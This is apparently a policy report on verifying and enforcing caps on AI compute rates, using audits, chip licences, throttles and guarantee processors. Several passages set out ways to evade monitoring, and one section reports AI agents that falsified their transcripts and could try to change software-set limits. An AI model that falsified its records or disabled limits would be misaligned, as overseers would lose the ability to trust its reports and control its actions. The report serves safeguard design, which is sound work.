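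The method also has limits. When a model reads a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stops affecting the result, so the rounding would not reveal an undeclared user in such a batch. DeepSeek's V4 uses software that makes results independent of batch size for prompts of any length. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding reveals whatever the rules need to check. His program does not cover training and has so far imitated only dense models on Nvidia chips, although his tests with real chips included mixture-of-experts models.

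Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for rival states that combines recomputation with traffic recording. The operator commits to evidence of all its work, and the verifier audits random samples. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The system is meant to deter operators who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. This requires an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, because faulty chips can also cause them, and treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

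In the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one reader objected that an operator would have to freeze all its software or recheck it after every update. The reader expected this to slow down honest work too, so companies would move serious projects to unmonitored hardware. The objection is weaker for inference, because Cankaya used standard software without special settings, and an auditor only needs to know which version the operator ran. It remains serious for training and for the many experimental programs that researchers write.

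### Accounting for all of a data center's capacity

Recomputation can show that the declared work is real, but an operator might do other work on the same chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a check for this called compute accounting. Auditors repeat part of the declared work on secure chips to confirm that the records are accurate. They then add up the computation in all the records and compare it with the total they estimate from physical sensors such as power meters. If the records add up to less than the estimate, some of the chips' activity is unexplained.

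Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, and its power draw shows that all of them are busy. The operator declares that the chips are generating 140 million tokens per second with the DeepSeek model from the earlier example. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, that work needs only 70,000 chips, so 30,000 are unexplained. But if the operator persuades the auditors that each chip can generate only 1,400 tokens per second with this model, the declared work appears to need all 100,000. The 30,000 spare chips, working at 40% of peak, could then perform more operations than all the declared work requires.

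The accounts are therefore only as reliable as the auditors' estimate of how efficiently a workload can run. Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency, and the power draw that should accompany it, among the unsolved research problems. They also want tests to detect code or data designed to fool the partial recomputation. They expect that operators could evade technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

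For that reason, their six largely independent layers of verification include whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence as well as network recorders, sensors and security features in the chips. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so it fits a cap on total computation better than a cap on rate. Random sampling could still help find a short burst afterwards. If a site ran at the cap for a month except for ten minutes at three times the cap, that burst would account for about 0.07% of the month's operations. A sample of 3,200 records would have roughly a 90% chance of including at least one from the burst, but the system would have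 finished its work long before then.

### Telling inference from training

Aguirre's rate cap applies to inference, so regulators would need to distinguish inference from training. Training often produces a recognizable pattern in power use, because all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results at the same time. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, the power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. A server running inference on a language model under steady demand stayed near 2.8 kilowatts, with occasional sudden drops.

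The UN brief lists the split between training and inference as something inspectors can check now or soon. That seems plausible for an honest operator, but a dishonest one could run pointless calculations to smooth out the swings. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at practice problems, and the developer then adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation may go into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. An operator could run a swarm of agents, change the weights very slightly, and call it a training run.

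Regulators could avoid the question by applying the rate cap to all computation, whatever its purpose, though the largest permitted training run would then take at least 116 days.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of these measurements only work at data centers that inspectors know about. A single site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, since its servers alone would be rated at 88 megawatts. But agents that exchange text need very little bandwidth, so the operator of a swarm could spread it over many buildings. Vercellino and colleagues report that data centers that rent space to several customers typically range from 500 kilowatts to 20 megawatts. By their figures, a site with one megawatt of servers holds about 1,100 H100s, so about 90 such sites would be enough for a system whose peak throughput is at the cap.

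The governor's permission would not cover all of these arrangements, because it applies only to clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more with fast connections between them. An operator with 113 separate clusters of 900 chips would stay below that threshold at every site but exceed the rate cap in total. The operator would still be legally required to report any model that runs above 10^18 FLOP/s overall, but no device would enforce this.

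Finding hidden capacity therefore depends on knowing where chips go after they leave the factory. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips separately from unreported use of known sites. To find these hidden chips, they would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, with satellite images and public information as weaker supplements. Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. Even then, a world with the equivalent of ten million H100s would have 150,000 unaccounted for, enough for one system at the cap and half of another.

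### What inspectors would learn

Strong verification requires detailed records, which contain customers' conversations and companies' secrets. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He answers that oversight could use only telemetry (automatic readings from the chips), without access to data or models, and that anyone could inspect the software to check this. Telemetry would probably be enough to measure the computation rate at a company that does not tamper with its chips.

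Cankaya doubts that such totals are enough between rivals. He wants evidence that identifies every run of a model, partly because the treaty he has in mind would also restrict which models states may use and for what. A rate cap needs less detailed evidence, but an adversary could falsify a total unless auditors can trace it to individual pieces of work. In his design, the secure facility can be used to answer only questions that both sides have agreed on in advance, and the confidential data stays at the operator's site.

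A verifier could also guess what the hashes conceal. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up the matches. According to Cankaya and colleagues, one specialized chip could reconstruct meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each package or computing each hash over a longer stretch of data. The operator would still have to store everything its customers received for as long as the agreement required, perhaps a year, and hackers or the operator's own government might want that archive.

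### From quarterly estimates to attested figures

Aguirre's plan could begin before this equipment is in place. A standards body, such as NIST in the United States and later an international one, would first write a detailed method for counting the FLOP used to train and run a model and the FLOP/s at which it runs. Companies could then make their quarterly estimates from chip inventories, electricity bills and token counts. He says the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already published counting guidelines, but that they are less precise than his proposal and leave out more of the computation.

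Quarterly estimates would help regulators measure totals and identify companies near the caps, but regulators could not use them to enforce a limit on rate. The ten-minute burst at three times the cap would add about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s to a quarter's average, or 0.02% of the cap. Until better measurements are available, a regulator who wanted to limit rate would have to rely on peak throughput. Aguirre's liability rules already take a similar approach, requiring a developer who claims exemption for low computation to give a credible estimate of the *maximum* inference rate.

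The standards would become stricter over time, until every output carried attested figures. In an attested report, the chip signs the figures with a secret key that its owner cannot read. The signature proves which chip sent the report and that nobody altered it afterward. It is useful only if the chip counts correctly and keeps its key secret, and Cankaya does not expect a government to trust a rival's hardware to do either. Attestation may be enough for companies inside one country, but between rival states the network recorders and recomputation would have to support or replace it.

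## Limiting the rate in firmware and hardware

Measurements at a data center usually reveal a violation of a cap only afterwards, but a mechanism on the chip could stop it as it began. Engineers have proposed four kinds: throttles that slow a chip down, licences that run out after a fixed amount of computation, connection lists that limit which chips can work together, and sealed modules that check each chip's work against a set of rules. Chips on sale today contain some of the parts these mechanisms need, though manufacturers designed those parts for other purposes.

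### Throttles

A chip performs up to a fixed number of operations per clock cycle, so halving the clock speed halves its peak throughput. An H100 at half speed peaks at about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a system at the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s could contain 200,000 of them instead of 100,000. Operators can already lower the clock speeds of data-center chips or set a power limit, which slows a chip whenever it would otherwise exceed that limit. They do this to save electricity and can undo it at any time. Enforcing a cap this way would require chips that accept new settings only with the governor's signature.

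Slowing a chip's arithmetic hardly affects a single fast copy of a model, because the copy spends almost all its time waiting for memory. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for controls that act on memory instead. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running the matrix multiplications typical of language models, and either cut one resource to an eighth or made one delay eight times longer. Lengthening the delay of the chip's shared cache, a small store of recently used data, cut performance by 80% when the model was writing tokens but barely affected it when the model was reading its input. Shrinking the cache cut performance when the model was reading but barely affected it when the model was writing.

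A regulator could therefore use the cache delay to limit speed, which a cap in FLOP/s cannot do. If the result carried over to the earlier example of an H100 with one user, that user's rate would fall from 48 tokens per second to about 10, close to a person's pace. Services that batch many users would probably slow down less, because a chip with more arithmetic to do can keep computing while it waits for data.

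The added circuits are tiny, and the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Ma and Forzani prefer slowing a chip to shutting it down because a shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Their results come only from simulation, and they leave open how to detect that an AI system needs slowing. Detection is easier with a rate cap, since a counter of operations could trigger the throttle.

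### Licences that run out

A licence limits how much a chip may compute before it needs new permission. The chip needs a counter of its remaining operations and the governor's public key, neither of which its owner can alter. To renew the licence, the chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the governor. The governor signs a message containing the number, the chip's identity and an amount of computation. The chip checks the signature with the public key, adds the amount to its counter and subtracts each operation it performs. Because the random number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or runs at reduced capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these two options.

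In this design the governor stops a chip by withholding permission, so it never has to send a command to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block such a command. They conclude that withholding permission is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

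A licence for an amount of computation limits the rate only if it also expires. Suppose an operator has 400,000 H100s, which together could run at four times the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. To enforce the cap over every 15 minutes, the governor would license 9 × 10^22 FLOP at a time, or 2.25 × 10^17 per chip, a quarter of what each chip could do in that time. If the licences didn't expire, the operator could save up a day's worth and run the chips at four times the cap for six hours.

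The chip therefore needs a clock that its owner cannot reset. It would also need about a hundred licence renewals a day, or around 440 a second across the system. A server could easily handle this, but a person carrying licences into a data center without an internet connection could not. A better design for a rate cap might be a monthly licence that sets how much the chip may do in each 15 minutes, with the chip enforcing that limit itself. For total budgets, the monthly amount alone would be enough.

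Another mismatch is that licences apply to individual chips, while the cap applies to a system. Licensing therefore still requires deciding which chips count as one system before the governor can divide an allowance among them.

Existing chips can do some of this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a licence could set maximum values for the counters inside an H100. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined opponent, because software can reach the counters. A more secure design by James Petrie spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each checking licences independently. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

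*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) also proposed a version that needs no new hardware. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip's components, and the manufacturer can update it. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year if they have three fairly common features: they accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, refuse to return to an older version, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Without this memory, an owner might be able to reset the counter by restarting the chip.

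### Connection lists

Aguirre suggests that a governor could also use connection lists to set a speed limit. The length of each chip's list would follow from the cap:

number of chips allowed = cap / peak throughput per chip

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 101,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s, and Aguirre's earlier cap of 10^16 FLOP/s allows 10 H100s or 4 B200s. An operator who kept 101,000 chips on the list but replaced the H100s with B200s would reach 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the governor should limit the sum of the chips' ratings, not their number. The groups of chips allowed to communicate also must not overlap, because if chip A can communicate with B, and B with C, then A and C can pass messages through B.

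Encryption could enforce the list of chips that each chip may send data to. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design in which a security processor beside each chip encrypts all data leaving the chip. Before a job starts, the processor requests permission from the governor to send data to certain other chips and receives their public keys. It generates a key for its own data and sends that key, in encrypted form, only to those chips, so any other chip that intercepted the data could not read it. The governor can attach a time or bandwidth limit to the permission.

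A complete ban on outside connections would make a data center useless, since it has to receive requests and send answers. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest allowing full-speed communication within the group and very limited bandwidth beyond it, and leave the right limit to further research.

That limit would seriously hinder training. Suppose a developer splits a training run across ten groups of chips, each with a full copy of a model with a trillion weights. After each ten-second step, the groups have to combine their updates to the weights. At two bytes per weight, each group sends 2 terabytes per step, or 200 gigabytes per second. If the governor allowed only 1 gigabyte per second, each exchange would take more than half an hour.

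Agents need far less bandwidth than training does. Suppose ten groups split the work of a GPT-4-class swarm that runs at the cap and writes about 180 million tokens per second. If the groups sent each other every token, at four bytes per token, each would send about 72 megabytes per second and receive about 650. Both rates fit within the 1 gigabyte per second that made training impractical, and most agents would exchange only summaries. Each group could also run at the full cap. The swarm would then run at ten times the permitted rate and could still coordinate by exchanging part of its text.

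Tightening the limit would not solve this. A chat service the size of a swarm has to send its customers as much text as the agents send each other, so any link wide enough for ordinary customers is wide enough for agents to coordinate. Connection lists can therefore limit large training runs but are much less useful against swarms.

Very short lists would also limit the size of the model, because the chips must hold its weights. Ten H100s have 800 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for a trillion weights at one byte each but enough at 4 bits each.

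Even the limit on training may not last. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite Google DeepMind researchers who trained models across separate sites with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got comparable results. That would reduce the 200 gigabytes per second in the example above to 2. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend using connection lists only together with mechanisms that track total computation.

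### A guarantee processor beside every chip

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It puts the AI chip and a small guarantee processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor checks the chip's work against a set of rules and can block anything that breaks them. New rules take effect only after the parties in charge sign them, and these parties can range from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the processor does not install updates on schedule, perhaps every three months, it stops the chip.

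Guarantee processors could count the operations behind a result even when thousands of chips contribute to it. Each processor attaches a signed receipt to the data it sends out, stating how much computation produced that data. The next processor adds the amounts on the receipts it receives to its own chip's work and passes on the sum. A rate cap would also require timestamps on the receipts, so that a processor could add up the computation from the past 15 minutes and withhold any output whose total exceeded the limit. The receipts would in effect form Aguirre's compute causal graph.

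The chain of receipts ends when data leaves the sealed devices. If one agent posts a message on a website and another reads it, the second agent's guarantee processor receives ordinary text without a receipt. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A developer could build a large system from several models that pass each other short outputs, and each device would register only its own part. They suggest requiring an authenticated connection between each model and a human user, which would prevent a developer from passing off one model's output as a person's request. But most of what an agent reads comes from programs, so a strict version of this requirement would exclude most agents.

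Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would use about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations demanded it.

The guarantee processor can also be retrofitted to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne's most promising retrofit replaces the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data center. The card already handles the traffic between servers and can read the chip's memory directly, and companies other than the chip's maker can build one. But an attacker could detach the replacement card more easily than a processor on the chip itself.

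### How soon each device could be ready

Al Ramiah and colleagues collected estimates of the development time for several devices in 2025. The table adds the estimates for hardware counters that Ansari reports and the simulated throttles:

| Device | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences through firmware | Within a year | Owners may tamper with the firmware or forge licences |
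| Connection limits set by cables and network equipment | Less than a year | Agents need little bandwidth, and the operator controls the building |
| Operation counters in hardware | 18 months to 4 years | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Several years | Nobody has proved that the enclosure is secure |
| Throttles in the memory system | No estimate | Results only from simulation |

These times run from when developers start work and generally assume that chip makers help. They leave out the time a new device needs to spread. Ansari cites a further four years for hardware counters to spread. Connection lists built into the chip, unlike the version in the table, would also take several years.

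Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading chip designs. The previous generation of chips would then remain useful for developing frontier models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the older chips would become obsolete for that purpose between late 2030 and late 2034. A rate cap might take longer to become effective, because chips too slow for training a leading model can still run agents.

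### What earlier locks showed

Manufacturers have locked hardware remotely for years. Intel's On Demand program sold server processors with some features switched off until customers paid to unlock them, and IBM sells extra computing capacity in a similar way. Apple can disable a lost phone. These programs show that remote control works technically and that business customers will tolerate it. They are weak evidence about rate caps, because Intel's customers could pay to unlock what they wanted, and a company under a rate cap could not.

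A harder test came in February 2021, when Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved the mining speed. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. The limit held for about a month, until Nvidia accidentally removed it in a test version of its driver software. Nvidia then sold cards with a stronger limiter, but mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed on them by August 2021 and 100% in May 2022, about a year after the first of these cards went on sale.

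Miners had the cards at home and earned money from every improvement, much like an AI company that could sell more output by evading a cap. However, Nvidia's limiter had to detect one kind of calculation, so programmers could change the calculation until the limiter no longer responded. A counter of all operations would be harder to evade that way because it doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of calculation.

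Nvidia has also slowed chips permanently so that it could legally export them. When the United States restricted chips with fast connections in 2022, the company made the H800 for the Chinese market, with links that carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software that made up for much of the difference. The US government extended the restrictions to the H800 in 2023.

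The H20, the H100's successor in China, shows that a rule limiting arithmetic can still allow fast memory. Its dense 16-bit rating is 148 teraFLOP/s, about 15% of the H100's, but it reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. A single user who gets at most 48 tokens per second from an H100 could get 57 from an H20. At the cap, a system could contain about 676,000 H20s, with eight times the combined memory bandwidth of 101,000 H100s.

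### Tampering

An operator who wants to exceed the cap can attack the device that enforces it. Running at twice the cap takes about 100,000 additional H100s, so an attack that has to be repeated on each chip in a laboratory is of little use. A flaw in the firmware is far more serious, because the operator could exploit it on every chip at once.

Firmware is also vulnerable to physical interference. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone disturbs a chip as it starts up so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Newer chips may have defenses against this. Stolen signing keys would be worse, because whoever had them could issue valid licences for any chip.

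Enclosures protect against physical attacks by detecting them. The walls can contain a fine conducting mesh, and if someone drills through it, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip. IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices like this with the highest US government certification. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, although researchers broke an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

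AI chips are harder to enclose than those devices because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls. One enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but a single successful attack would remove the cap from every chip inside. With 72 chips per rack, an operator would have to open about 1,400 racks to remove the cap from 100,000 chips.

Where inspectors visit regularly, the device may only need to show that someone has opened it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Ansari argues for this standard because no hardware can be completely tamper-proof. Like other checks after the fact, it suits a cap on total computation better than a cap on rate.

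A state with its own chip factories has the simpler option of making chips without the device. Petrie and colleagues accept that such a state could gradually leave any agreement that relied on FlexHEG. Inspectors would have to monitor the factories as well.

The AI system could also be the attacker. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their transcripts, and an agent with broad access to a server might try to change a limit set in ordinary software. Ma and Forzani therefore put their throttles where no software can reach them, but they assume that neither the AI system nor a human attacker can alter the chip.

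### Who holds the keys

Whoever can remotely stop a company's chips has a great deal of power over the company. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments or corporations could use this power for political or commercial ends, and that criminals or a misaligned AI system might gain control of the enforcement mechanism and disable computers that people depend on. They think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

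The manufacturer controls the rate limit by default because it signs the firmware. This could let the US government shut off American chips in other countries. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, and the company replied publicly that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. A treaty that relied on licences would require rival states to accept the kind of foreign control over their chips that China objected to.

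Several parties could share control. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from some minimum number of governors, and Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. If a licence needs signatures from three of five governments, any three can approve a system and any three can block one. Sastry and colleagues compare such arrangements to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. They also note that giving every party a veto would let any one of them hold up useful work.

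Petrie and colleagues propose a minimum set of uses that no governor can take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in small groups or run models that the authorities had approved in advance. But nobody could reliably force owners to accept a correction, so an approved model that later turned out to be dangerous might stay approved.

Governments could avoid much of this by using the devices only to verify. A FlexHEG that signed reports without blocking anything would give a state no power to shut down its rival's data centers. But it would also leave the rate uncapped until someone acted on the reports.

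### Chips already sold

When a new device is introduced, the chips already in use lack it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing power will remain outside hardware controls for a substantial period. If a tenth of ten million H100-equivalents stayed outside these controls, they would be enough to run ten systems at the cap.

A firmware update could reach these chips faster than new hardware, but their owners would have to install it. Protection against reverting to an older version helps only after an owner has updated once. Governments could require the update by law, or manufacturers could refuse to support chips without it, but neither would work well on smuggled chips. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing before on-chip security features can verify anything, which is one reason they also consider devices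 outside the chip.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States has concentrated on where chips are rather than how fast they run. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place can send it a message, which the chip signs and sends back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Internet signals are slower, so the check can typically identify only the country. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. This requires chips to be able to prove their identity, as licences and connection lists would.

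In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-center operators monitor the use, condition and configuration of all their chips. The customer installs the software, which can only report this information. Regulators could get useful estimates from such software if the operator cooperated, but an operator who wanted to hide chips could leave them out.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what that version requires. According to a release from the House committee on China, cited in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department would have to implement location verification and study further safeguards. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지'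 의무화* (2026) describes lighter rules that accept some of companies' existing security practices and do not force them to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. None of these reports mentions a limit on computation rate, so a law requiring chips to enforce one would need a separate decision by Congress.

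## How efficiency gains change what a fixed cap allows

Even if every chip enforced a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s perfectly, an operator could get more done under it each year. Developers find ways to write a token or finish a job with fewer operations, so a system at the cap does more work. Models also get better results from the same number of operations, so each copy can do harder jobs. Chips get cheaper too, which lets more companies afford a system at the cap but does not change what the cap allows one system to do. People often merge these three trends into one figure for how fast AI is getting cheaper, and that figure does not measure how much more one capped system can do.

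Efficiency gains let more operators afford a system that reaches the cap. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. At that rate, the roughly $3 billion of H100s in a system at the cap would cost about $1.4 billion after three years and $220 million after ten. *Keep the Future Human* uses a faster rate, with the cost of the same performance falling 30% each year, which would bring the price down to about $85 million in ten years. Inspectors would then have many more operators to watch.

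When AI systems do research, making models more efficient to run has a different effect from making them more efficient to train. Chan and colleagues point out that if a model takes half as many operations to run, a company can run twice as many automated researchers. If it takes half as many to train, the company can train a better model with the same computation, which gives it better researchers but no more of them. Nobody knows how to combine the two gains in a single measure.

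Some of the improvement in results comes from using more operations rather than using them more efficiently. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between 3 and 18 times a year. With that cost held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Cost mattered much less on tests of mathematics and software engineering. Redwood Research attributes rising costs per task to models taking on longer tasks. On the longest tasks they can complete half the time, frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen. A system at the cap may therefore finish fewer tasks with each new model, but each task replaces more human work.

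### How developers get more from each operation

One way to improve efficiency is to use fewer of a model's weights for each token. GPT-4 reportedly uses about 16% of its weights per token. DeepSeek's V3, which came out 21 months later and does better on most tests, uses under 6%. V3 needs 74 gigaFLOP per token, versus 560 for GPT-4, so a system at the cap could run about 190 million human-speed copies of V3, up from 25 million for GPT-4. That is a 7.6-fold increase in 21 months, or about 3.2-fold per year.

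Among open models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts designs were the most cost-efficient at high accuracy, but dense models were cheaper at the lowest accuracy. They suggest that each expert must exceed some minimum size to be useful. The mixture-of-experts models in the data also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

Caching saves agents even more computation. In the coding agent runs analyzed in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% of tokens when the model reasoned least and 94% when it reasoned most. Without the cache, the model would have had to process about 10 to 18 times as many tokens. Operators already have most of this gain, though. Coding agents also use about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as multi-round chats about code, mainly because their input keeps growing, according to *How Do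 AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 40% fewer weights. With 40% fewer operations per token, an operator could run about 1.7 times as many copies under the same cap. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the computation used for the original, but the larger model's training would also count toward Aguirre's total cap.

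Lower precision lets the same chips perform more operations per second without reducing the number of operations per token, so whether it loosens a cap depends on how regulators count operations.

A developer can also use more computation in training to reduce the computation needed at inference, for example by training a smaller model on more data until it matches a larger one. Suppose an extra 10^26 FLOP of training, which would take a system running at the rate cap 11.6 days, reduces the computation per token by 10%. The savings would equal the extra training computation after 116 days. An operator who cannot legally run any faster might do this even if the savings never made up for the extra training. Aguirre's cap on total computation limits how far this can go.

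According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, when a model can already solve a task given enough inference, more inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. The data on reinforcement learning are limited, however. A rate cap would make training relatively more attractive.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Most estimates of efficiency gains measure the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. A rate cap limits how fast computation can be used to run a model, so these estimates apply to it only indirectly.

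The most common figure for efficiency gains is a factor of 3 a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text. The computation needed for a given score halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pretraining.

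*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models over a wider range of abilities than earlier work. It places many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that did not take the same tests. Chan and colleagues cite it for their estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, which is a little over a sixfold increase per year.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score, the paper fits a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. The median line implies a gain of 16 times a year, and a weighted average across scores implies 60. The paper forecasts a gain of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

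These figures measure how quickly others can catch up with an ability that some model already has, and they include training after pretraining. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions, which inflates the estimate. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, so they may need less training to reach a given score but more computation for each answer, which means fewer or slower answers under a rate cap.

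Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but it acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Researchers often have to estimate how much computation companies used, and some of the trend lines they fit to a few models imply gains of 30,000 times a year. A rate of 10 times a year would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two have fairly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of the difference.

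The gains may also depend on training runs getting larger. Researchers found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it largely replaced, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to this change. If improvements like this account for most of the historical rate of progress, progress should slow once a total cap stops training runs from growing. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of Aguirre's total cap, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

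### Prices per token and per task

Prices seem to offer a more direct measure of inference. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest available price, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which many companies can compete to serve, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about a factor of 3 per year.

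They compare this with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on constant hardware from 2023 to 2025. If that gain took two years, efficiency rose about 1.8-fold a year, which supports a lower rate than theirs.

In September 2026, Epoch AI announced that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman's estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching each level of performance, whatever the model, reasoning setting or number of tokens.

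Measured by price per token, the gains look much smaller. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices and adjusted them for model capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of only 1.7, while the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year.

Differences in method explain part of the gap. Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest option at each level, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, where many customers pay for other things, such as speed. Cheaper tokens also may not make tasks cheaper if newer models use more tokens per task. Zhu tried to settle this by calculating prices per task, but had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. The results don't show whether the price per task rose or fell, and Zhu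 withdrew an earlier finding about it.

| Estimate | What it measures at fixed performance | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Computation for pretraining | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), as Chan and colleagues use it | Computation for training | About 6 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Computation for all training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Computation for all training, when catching up | 16 to 60 times |
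| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 times, about 3 from algorithms |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest price of completing a task | 13 times |
| Zhu | List price per token | 1.7 times |

Token prices can't be converted directly into operations, because they also include the cost of hardware and electricity, the time a chip spends waiting for memory, and the seller's profit. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work with scanned financial records, lists October 2026 prices for several models. Claude Opus costs $4 per million tokens of new input and $20 per million tokens of output, although both take about the same amount of arithmetic. Cached input takes almost no arithmetic and costs $0.20 per million tokens, yet it made up about 30% of the cost of an average attempt by Claude Opus 5.5.

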